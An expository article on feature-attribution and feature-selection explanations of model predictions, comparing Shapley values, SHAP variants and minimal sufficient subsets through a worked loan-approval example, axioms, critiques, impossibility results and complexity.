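# Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets as explanations of model predictions

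## What the two kinds of explanation say about a prediction

A machine-learning model takes an input made up of features, such as the words of a film review or the fields of a loan form, and returns a prediction. Most models in wide use are too large for a person to follow the whole calculation, so researchers in explainable AI work on the narrower problem of identifying which features mattered for a given input and output. Their methods fall into two families. *Feature attribution* gives each feature a number that ranks it by importance. *Feature selection* picks out a group of features that is enough to produce the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) divides the field this way and treats each selected group as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model predicts this".

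The best-known attribution method is the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. The corresponding selection method is the minimal sufficient subset, a group of features that is enough to determine the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. For the same model and input, the two methods can emphasize different features even when both are calculated correctly. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that the methods measure different things, and that earlier work had mostly implicitly assumed that every prediction has a single correct explanation.

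A bank's loan program with three yes-or-no features can illustrate both kinds of explanation. The program approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a high income (a) and either has no debt (b) or has a guarantor (c). Otherwise it rejects the application (output 0). One applicant meets all three conditions, so the program approves her loan. Her three feature values form the *instance*, the input whose prediction needs explaining.

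### Sharing out the prediction

To find out what a feature contributes, we remove it and see how the output changes. Few models accept an input with missing features, so we have to choose replacement values. In the loan example, an absent feature counts as 0, which means that income is not high, the applicant has debt, or there is no guarantor. The *baseline* is the input that supplies these replacement values, here three zeros.

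For each subset S of the features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep the applicant's values. The function v is called the *value function*, or the characteristic function in game theory. For the loan, v is 1 for {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, and 0 for the empty set, each feature alone, and {b, c}.

The *marginal contribution* of a feature i to a subset S is the change when i joins, v(S with i) − v(S). It depends heavily on who is there already. A guarantor adds 1 to {a}, nothing to {a, b} and nothing to {b}, and no one of these figures has a better claim than the others to be the guarantor's real contribution. Shapley's way out was to average. Add the features one at a time in some order, note the change as each arrives, repeat for every possible order, and take the mean. Three features have six orders:

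| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

High income gets 2/3 of the credit, and the clean debt record and the guarantor get 1/6 each. These shares add up to 1 because the numbers in each row do. In every order, the output goes from 0 with no features present to 1 with all of them present.

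Writing out all the orders becomes hopeless as features multiply, and the usual formula groups them by the subset that has arrived before feature i. For a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The fraction looks forbidding but only counts orders. The |S| members of S can arrive before i in |S|! different sequences, the n − |S| − 1 features left over can arrive after it in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, and there are n! orders altogether. So the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For high income, the weights on the empty set, {b}, {c} and {b, c} are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the marginal contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which again gives 2/3. Each size of subset carries the same total weight, 1/n. What a feature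 does entirely alone therefore counts for as much as what it does when it arrives last, however many subsets of middling size lie between.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of fairness axioms. But the formula accepts any value function, so the analyst has to supply one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method and software, defines v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the instance's values on S. Absent features therefore vary across a population of possible inputs instead of being set to a baseline. Such averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer two optional simplifications. The first is to assume that the features are statistically independent. The second is to assume that the model is also linear, which allows each absent feature to be set to its mean,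 so the means serve as a baseline.

The choice of value function changes the Shapley values. Suppose all eight possible loan forms are equally common. Three of the eight lead to approval, so v of the empty set is now 3/8 instead of 0. Income alone gives 3/4, while {b}, {c} and {b, c} each give 1/2. The Shapley values are then 11/24 for high income and 1/12 for each of the other two features. They add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8. The features keep the same order, but income's value is now five and a half times that of each other feature, up from four times. A statement such as "income contributed 2/3" therefore has no definite meaning unless the value function is specified.

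### Picking out a group that is enough

A *sufficient subset* is a set of features that keeps the prediction the same, or nearly the same, when only those features stay at the instance's values. It is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. For the approved applicant, all three features together are sufficient but not minimal, because dropping either the guarantor or the debt record preserves the approval. Removing either feature from {a, b} makes the output fall to 0, and the same holds for {a, c}. Theל remaining pair, {b, c}, is not sufficient. The approval therefore has two minimal sufficient subsets, {a, b} (high income and no debt) and {a, c} (high income and a guarantor).

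A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any feature from it would mean the rest no longer guarantee the decision. A minimal subset need not be the smallest one. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a university admissions model with four features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. The model admits an applicant with all four, and this decision has three minimal subsets. One contains only work experience and grades. The other two each contain the first application and the exam, plus either work experience or grades. They are larger but still minimal, because all three features are needed to guarantee admission. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) calls minimal subsets "subset-minimal" and the smallest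 ones "cardinality-minimal".

One cannot in general work out the Shapley values from the minimal subsets, or the subsets from the values. Suppose a second bank's output is the sum of 2/3 of a point for high income, 1/6 for no debt and 1/6 for a guarantor. Each feature always adds the same amount, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as before. But the output now reaches 1 only with all three features, so the only minimal sufficient subset is {a, b, c}. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether the applicant needed both no debt and a guarantor, or only one of them.

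Two models can also have the same minimal subsets but different Shapley values. A third bank's model outputs 0.9 for high income alone, 1 for high income with either or both of the other features, and 0 whenever income is low. If the output has to stay at exactly 1, the minimal subsets are again {a, b} and {a, c}, but income's Shapley value is now 29/30 and the other two features get 1/60 each. The subsets alone don't show that income accounts for nearly all of the output. If the analyst accepts any output within 0.1 of the original, income becomes sufficient by itself and the other two features drop out of the explanation. The analyst has to choose this tolerance, much as they have to choose the value function for Shapley values.

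Both calculations run the model on altered versions of the applicant's form. The Shapley value averages the changes in output over all the alterations, including forms quite different from the applicant's, such as the one with no high income. The subset test checks only whether the output stays the same. Camburu and colleagues describe the first as the average importance of features on a neighbourhood of the instance, and the second as their importance for the instance in isolation. In the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu calls these "neighbourhood" and "pointwise" explanations. The two often agree, as when a review contains a single phrase that a sentiment model reacts to and both methods identify that phrase. Camburu and colleagues suspect that such easy cases have helped to hide the difference.

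### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The definition above leaves open what happens to the features outside the subset, and researchers have settled this in three ways.

The least demanding test of sufficiency sets the features outside the subset to a baseline. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use it for what they call sufficient input subsets. They fix a threshold τ for the decision, replace every feature outside the subset with its average over the data, and count the subset as sufficient if the model's output still reaches τ. The choice of baseline matters. On their data, masking with zeros changed predictions more than masking with averages did, which they took as a sign that zeros carry unwanted information.

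A much stricter test fixes the features in the subset and requires the prediction to hold for every possible combination of values of the features outside it. A minimal subset that passes is an *abductive explanation*, which Shih and colleagues call a prime-implicant explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues extend the definition to models that output a number by requiring only that the prediction stay sufficiently close to the original.

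A probabilistic test lies between these. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) draw the features outside the subset at random from some distribution and require the prediction to stay the same with a probability of at least τ, which they set at 0.95. For text, they replace the other words with similar words of the same part of speech. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together pass the test for a positive prediction. For tables, they fill in the other columns from rows of real data. One of their models predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the prediction "bad loan", but for a "good loan" prediction with a score between 649 and 699, the rule also had to include the size of the loan. When several rules pass, they prefer the one that applies to the most inputs.

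A subset that passes the strict test also passes the other two, provided that the baseline and the random draws are inputs that could really occur. But a subset can easily pass one of the other tests and fail the strict one. If nine in ten of the bank's applicants have no debt, six in ten have a guarantor, and the two are independent, then 96 per cent of applicants with a high income get a loan, so high income alone is sufficient at a threshold of 0.95. If instead half of the applicants have no debt and half have a guarantor, the figure is 75 per cent and high income alone is not sufficient, even though the bank's program is the same.

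The baseline test can also mislead. For example, a model might output 1 when two yes-or-no features agree. If both are "yes" in the instance and "no" in the baseline, the model already outputs 1 at the baseline, so the empty set counts as sufficient, whereas the strict test requires both features. Carter and colleagues' procedure returns no subset when the model already reaches the decision at the baseline, because they consider it hard to say what about such an input is responsible for a default decision.

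The baseline test and the strict test agree for the approved loan because the bank's program is *monotone*, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. Setting the remaining features to 0 is therefore the worst case, so if the loan is still approved then, it is approved whatever their values. Shih and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the smallest subsets of any monotone yes-or-no classifier with yes-or-no features. They also describe a classifier that is not monotone, for which the two tests give very different results. They trained it to guess the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican who had voted yes seven times, the classifier still predicts "Republican" if three of his yes votes are kept and every other vote is set to no. Guaranteeing that prediction whatever the remaining votes are requires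 fixing at least nine votes. Under the strict test, this single prediction has 30 minimal subsets.

The strict test also gives a yes-or-no notion of importance. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of it, and *irrelevant* otherwise. All three features are relevant to the approved loan, and income belongs to both explanations. A fourth field that the program ignores, such as whether the applicant applied online, would be irrelevant.

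A feature can also be irrelevant to one prediction even though the model uses it for others. A second applicant has a guarantor and no debt, but a low income. The bank rejects her, and her low income alone guarantees the rejection. That makes {a} the only abductive explanation, so her debt record and guarantor are irrelevant, although both affect the decision for other applicants. Her Shapley values from the all-zero baseline are 0 for every feature, including income, because her income already equals its baseline value and the output never changes. An analyst who wants to use attribution to explain rejections has to choose a different baseline or average over a population.

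### Where the two ideas came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game. The next year he and Martin Shubik applied it to voting. Their value function is 1 for a coalition that can pass a motion and 0 for one that cannot, so a member's power is the share of joining orders in which her arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The loan example has the same form as a committee in which a has a veto and needs the support of either b or c.

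It took more than half a century for Shapley values to catch on as a way of explaining single predictions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated feature values as players and used sampling to avoid evaluating exponentially many subsets. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with introducing Shapley values for this purpose. An older technique for linear regression had used the same formula but handled absent features by retraining the model without them, once for every subset. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, in which a constant plus one number per feature approximates the output. Marques-Silva and colleagues, among SHAP's sharpest critics, call it arguably the most popular attribution method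 in explainable AI.

The selection approach developed within about a year. Shih and colleagues borrowed prime implicants from logic, where the term means a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a formula is true, and computed them for a class of probabilistic models. Ribeiro and colleagues published anchors in the same year, and Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own notion. The papers by Carter and colleagues and by Ignatiev and colleagues both circulated in 2018 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2019. Ignatiev and colleagues extended the strict test to any model that can be written as a set of logical or arithmetical constraints, including small neural networks. They call their explanations "abductive" after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it.

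Marques-Silva and colleagues trace SHAP's misleading scores to its value function and do not object to Shapley's formula. In their account, most later measures of voting power kept the value function that Shapley and Shubik had used, which indicates whether a coalition wins, while SHAP replaced it with an expected output that has no counterpart in work on voting power.

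## What the uniqueness proof establishes and what it assumes

Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies to games and does not specify how to turn a model into one. Critics of Shapley explanations mostly object to that step or doubt that conditions suited to dividing money also suit input features.

### The four axioms

Write N for the set of features and φ(i) for the score that some rule gives to feature i.

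- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). They account for the whole gap between the model's output for the instance and the value when every feature is absent.
- *Symmetry*: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every subset S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j). Two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- *Null player*: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every subset S, then φ(i) = 0. A feature that never changes the value gets nothing. Many authors call this the dummy axiom.
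- *Additivity*: if v and u are two games with the same players, each player's score in the game v + u is the sum of its scores in v and in u. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, apply this to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. An analyst can explain each member separately and combine the scores in the same proportions.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

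The proof begins with *unanimity games*. In the unanimity game on a group T of players, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. The proof scales this game so that a coalition containing all of T is worth some amount w instead of 1. Players outside T never change a coalition's worth, so they get 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so their scores are equal by symmetry and add up to w by efficiency. Each member therefore gets w/|T|.

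Every game is a sum of scaled unanimity games, plus the constant v(∅). To find the amounts, go through the groups from smallest to largest and give each one whatever value the groups inside it leave unexplained:

w(T) = v(T) − v(∅) − Σ w(R),

where the sum runs over the non-empty proper subsets R of T. Additivity then allows us to add up each player's scores from the separate games:

φ(i) = Σ w(T) / |T|,

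where the sum runs over the groups T that contain i. This leaves no room for choice, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. Shapley's average over orders of arrival does satisfy them, so it is that rule.

In the loan example with a baseline of zeros, each feature is worth 0 on its own. The pairs {a, b} (high income and no debt) and {a, c} (high income and a guarantor) each have an amount of 1. All three features together are also worth 1, but the amounts for the two pairs already add up to 2, so the amount for {a, b, c} is −1. Income's score is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the debt record and the guarantor each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This method gives the same scores as before without listing any orders.

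Without additivity, the other three axioms don't single out the Shapley value. A rule that gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, and it would give each of the three loan features 1/3. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss a rule of this kind in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that the sum of two games has little natural meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". For an ensemble of decision trees, adding games does correspond to something in the model. But the proof also needs additivity for games like the one worth −1 in the loan example, and no part of the bank's program subtracts a point when an applicant meets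 all three conditions.

### The properties that SHAP uses instead

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three properties. *Local accuracy* is efficiency applied to one prediction, so a constant plus the feature scores must equal the model's output. *Missingness* requires a score of 0 for any feature absent from the input. *Consistency* requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be at least as large too.

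Consistency comes from a later proof by the economist Peyton Young that doesn't use additivity. As *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) explains, Young showed that efficiency, symmetry and *marginality* also uniquely determine the Shapley value. Marginality means that a player that makes the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both. This is easier to defend for features than additivity, because it doesn't require adding games together.

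Lundberg and Lee also claimed that their three properties make symmetry unnecessary. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) disproves this with a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each feature by how much adding it changes the prediction. In the loan example, the order a, b, c gives the debt record all the credit and the other two features none. The rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but its scores are not Shapley values. Requiring symmetry as well fixes the proof.

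Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, a variant for neural networks that applies the Shapley value layer by layer, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, if a function multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is all zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Deep SHAP instead gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two features first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first.

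### Choosing the game

Analysts mostly use three value functions, which differ in what they do with the absent features:

- The *baseline* version replaces them with the values of one fixed reference input.
- The *marginal* version, also called interventional, draws them from the data without regard to the features that are present, and averages the model's output.
- The *conditional* version averages the output only over inputs that share the instance's values on the features that are present.

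In the loan example, switching from a baseline of zeros to independent fair coins lowered income's score from 2/3 to 11/24. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, but for different games, the first with a total of 1 to share out and the second with a total of 5/8. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That conclusion goes a little far, since the theorem still rules out every other split once the analyst has fixed a game. But the theorem can't settle a disagreement between two analysts who fixed different games.

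When the features are independent, as the coins are, the marginal and conditional versions are the same. When the features are dependent, even "marginal" is ambiguous, because it can mean drawing the absent features together, as they occur in the data, or drawing each one separately. Suppose a model multiplies two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, that are always equal and are "yes" half the time. Its average output is 1/2 if the features are drawn together and 1/4 if they are drawn separately. The model outputs 1 for an instance with two yeses, so the Shapley values for that instance sum to 1/2 with the first method and 3/4 with the second.

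The name SHAP can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee define it using the conditional one, but KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, treats the features as independent, so Kumar and colleagues class it as an interventional method. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, warns that the marginal one can mislead when features are highly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

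The analyst must also decide which output to explain. A credit model may produce a probability, the logarithm of the odds, or a yes or no. Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared these outputs for the same logit and probit models in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*. They found that the signs of the scores and the most important feature could change from one output to another.

### A feature that the model never reads

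Suppose the bank gives a gold card to every customer with a high income and to nobody else. The application form now has a fourth field, g, which records whether the applicant has the card. The bank's program does not use this field. The other three fields are still independent, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the applicant meets all the conditions and holds a card.

| Feature | Baseline of zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
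|---|---|---|---|
| High income (a) | 2/3 | 11/24 | 7/32 |
| No debt (b) | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/32 |
| Guarantor (c) | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/32 |
| Gold card (g) | 0 | 0 | 7/32 |
| Total | 1 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

The conditional version gives the card more than twice as much credit as the debt record, even though the program reads the debt record and not the card. Anyone who knows that the applicant holds a card also knows that her income is high, so whichever of those two features is added first gets the credit. The null-player axiom still holds, because the card changes the conditional average and so is not a null player in that game. The axiom applies to v, though people naturally read it as a guarantee about the model.

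Sundararajan and Najmi give an even simpler case. The model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all of the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but one very rare input has x = 5 and y = 5. Either value identifies that input, so x and y get 11.25 each. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of its ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. With continuous measurements, there may be no other patient who shares any of the instance's exact values. Every feature then identifies the patient by itself, and all ten get identical scores. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

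Adding the card also changes the scores of features unrelated to it. Income and the card together get 7/16, slightly less than the 11/24 that income had alone, while the debt record and the guarantor each gain a little. This is because the debt record adds more when it comes after a feature that reveals a high income, and there are now two such features. Kumar and colleagues prove the general point for a model with features A, B and an exact copy of B. They imagine two fairness audits of the same function, where B is a sensitive attribute and the copy looks harmless, and the auditors would get different scores depending on whether they listed the copy as a feature.

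The list of features also explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections, that conditional scores violate additivity. They explain y² with y as the only player, x with x as the only player, and y² + x with both, and the scores for the first two functions don't add up to the scores for the sum. If both features are players every time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from the sum.

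The marginal version avoids these problems by running the model on inputs that can't occur, such as a customer with a high income and no gold card. The bank's program gives sensible answers to such forms because it ignores the card, but a trained model may not. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. Drawing x₃ without regard to the other two almost always gives a value that isn't their product, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for kinds of input that were absent from its training data. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

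### Explaining the model or explaining the data

One reply to these objections is that the two versions are useful for different purposes. Suppose a second bank's program reads the gold card where the first reads income. The programs make the same decision for every real applicant. The marginal version gives 11/24 to whichever field the program reads and 0 to the other, while the conditional version gives the same scores for both programs. An engineer who wants to know what the code does needs the marginal version. The conditional version's indirect credit is useful evidence for an auditor who wants to know whether decisions follow a sensitive attribute through a proxy, as when a lender uses postcodes in place of race.

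Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, similarly distinguish *algorithmic* importance, which concerns one fitted predictor, from *statistical* importance, which concerns the relation between features and outcome in the population. They also argue that when features overlap, the right measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which measurements to pay for should treat shared information as redundant, while someone studying genes that rise and fall together may reasonably credit several of them for the same signal.

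This seems right, but both versions are still hard to use. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires information about how the features depend on one another, for exponentially many subsets, and the model being explained may contain little of that information. The marginal version depends on how the model behaves on inputs where nobody has reason to trust it.

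Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge and dropping symmetry. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders that put causes before their effects. A high income leads the bank to issue the card, so income would always come before the card. The card would then add nothing, and income would be assigned the whole 7/16. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst claims to know about causes.

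Sundararajan and Najmi instead look for axioms that apply to the model itself. They prove that the baseline version is the only method that satisfies the null-player axiom, linearity, symmetry and two further conditions. One is that changing a feature's units or zero point must not change its score. The other is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall as its value rises. The conditional version can break this last condition even for the function 100x + y.

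Their theorem still doesn't rule out every other method, because replacing its last condition with one called proportionality makes integrated gradients the unique method. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the instance. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zeros and values of 5 and 1, it gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the values, while the baseline Shapley version gives 170 and 46. The analyst also has to supply the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider an advantage in some cases. For example, a baseline that shares a rejected applicant's age confines the explanation to things she could change.

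### Whether the axioms suit explanations

Even with an agreed value function, the axioms may not describe a good explanation. They give a sensible result for a linear model with independent features, where each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. Any subset that leaves out a factor has an average output of zero, so every feature gets exactly 1/d of the output, even if one value is a hundred times another. They consider this uninformative, but equal credit can be defended on the grounds that a factor's size is a poor guide to its importance. If we measure one factor in centimetres instead of metres and have the model divide by 100, its value becomes a hundred times larger and the output stays the same.

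The uniqueness theorem covers every game and does not assume that a group's value is the sum of its members' contributions, although *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) objects that the Shapley framework does assume this. However, the scores are also the best additive approximation to the game under a particular weighting of the subsets, and that approximation can be poor. For the loan with a baseline of zeros, the approximation puts the value of income alone at 2/3, when it is actually 0. The paper proposes learning an increasing transformation of the values that makes them additive, which can help when a group is worth roughly as much as its best member. No such transformation works for the loan, because each feature alone is worth 0 and the right pair is worth 1.

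Kumar and colleagues also ask whether Shapley values give people the kind of explanation they want. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the output was f(x) rather than the average, which may not be a possible outcome. With the fair coins the average is 3/8, but an applicant either gets the loan or doesn't. Kumar and colleagues borrow another example from the literature on explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as incompatible with dividing credit among all three factors. However, the example has the same logical form as the bank's program, so a baseline of zeros gives the temperature 2/3. This ranks the temperature first, as people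 do, although people would leave the mutations out.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that the axioms should refer to every subset of features. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Users take a larger value to mean a more important feature, but the number doesn't correspond to anything one could measure separately.

The mismatch is clearest when people use the scores to choose features. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer et al., 2021) uses toy games to argue that the axioms can work against that goal. In its "taxicab" game, a group is worth as much as its best member. Suppose three features are worth 3, 7 and 10 alone. Their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, even though the best feature achieves the full 10 by itself and adding the other two gains nothing. Those two are not null players, because each adds value when it joins before any better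 feature, so the formula has to give them credit.

### What the scores cannot reveal about small changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. A single feature x follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Raising x further would lower her score, which is highest at x = 1, but she might conclude the opposite from the positive Shapley value.

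Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turn this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Conditional SHAP generally fails the linearity condition when features are dependent, as the y² example shows, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

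The user in the theorem wants to distinguish two ways in which the output could depend on a feature within some distance δ of its current value. For example, it might rise or fall. She sees only the attribution, and she may use any decision rule, including a random one. Her *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models of one kind, that she recognises the model as that kind. Her *specificity* is the corresponding probability for the other kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

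specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves equality.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose its values are uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, the instance is 0.1, and δ is 0.2. The user cares about the model's behavior between −0.1 and 0.3, which is a fifth of the range. By completeness, the score is f(0.1) minus the average output. We can give the average any value by changing the model only over the other four-fifths of the range. A model that rises in the user's interval and one that falls there can therefore both have any given score. With more features, we can use a model that ignores all but one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

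The theorem requires the baseline distribution to put some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, because the proof redraws the curve there. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the instance with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which would still exclude the yes-or-no fields of the loan form.

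The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, so SHAP could still do well on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and the instance at x = 1. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature, they used attribution methods to judge whether increasing it would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the instance, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was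 near chance on the images. The SHAP scores in these tests were sampled approximations, so some of the failure could come from estimation error.

Mathematically, Shapley values compare an instance with a baseline and aren't meant to predict the effect of small changes, but people do use them this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The null-player axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero, but a feature with a zero score may still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features of a suitably smooth model for sensitivity, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real effects found.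 The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Axioms for redundant features

Two recent proposals change the rules so that a score of zero has a definite meaning. Both concern a feature's importance across a population, where v(S) measures how well the features in S predict the outcome.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a single "minimal axiom", that a feature should get zero if and only if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. Shapley values violate this axiom. In a simulation with two features whose correlation is 0.6, the outcome depends on only one of them, but the other also gets a positive score. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only to features that add nothing to any subset, whereas the minimal axiom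 applies to any feature that adds nothing to the full set of others.

The new axiom handles exact copies poorly. Income tells nothing new to someone who already knows about the gold card, and vice versa, so both features would get zero, although income matters more than any other feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out duplicates beforehand. Their assumption still allows near-copies. For these, the axiom suits someone who wants a short list of features better than someone who wants to know which features carry the signal. Du and colleagues defend the second purpose and would not treat credit for shared information as a mistake.

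*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum of each feature's marginal contributions instead of the average that Shapley uses. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The minimum contributions of X₁ and X₂ are 0 because they add nothing once X₃ is known, while the minimum for X₃ is 1 because the other two features can't replace it.

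This works only if a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to any larger one, a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call *null monotonicity*. They argue that it holds for prediction across a population if the outcome doesn't influence the features and no effects cancel by coincidence. It can easily fail for a single prediction. In the loan example with a baseline of zeros, income adds nothing by itself but turns a rejection into an approval when the applicant also has no debt. Every feature's minimum contribution is then 0, so the method would rate no feature as important to the approval.

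Minimal sufficient subsets deal with such combinations directly, but they have no uniqueness theorem. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) looked for counterparts of Shapley's axioms among methods that select a group of features. They found versions of symmetry, the null-player axiom and marginality, but not of efficiency or additivity, and these properties don't single out one method. For the approved loan, their version of symmetry means only that if {a, b} is a best group, then {a, c} must be one too, since the debt record and the guarantor are interchangeable.

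## Complexity proofs: when exact answers can be computed

After choosing a value function, an analyst still has to compute the scores. The Shapley formula uses v(S) for all 2^n subsets of the n features. The loan example has eight subsets. A model with 30 features has more than a billion, and for a small image of 784 pixels, the number of subsets has 237 digits. In the marginal and conditional versions, each v(S) is also an average over many inputs.

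A problem can be easy even if its formula is slow to compute, since a cleverer method might avoid listing the subsets. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. A problem is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P") if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us count such solutions in polynomial time, which is at least as hard as finding one. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Where this section calls a problem "hard", it assumes that belief is correct.

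### Why the average output decides the matter

By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values add up to the instance's output minus the model's average output, so anyone who has all the values can work out the average. With fair-coin features, the average is the fraction of inputs the model accepts, which gives the number of accepted inputs. In the loan example the values add up to 5/8, so the average is 3/8 and three of the eight possible forms lead to a loan. Computing Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting accepted inputs.

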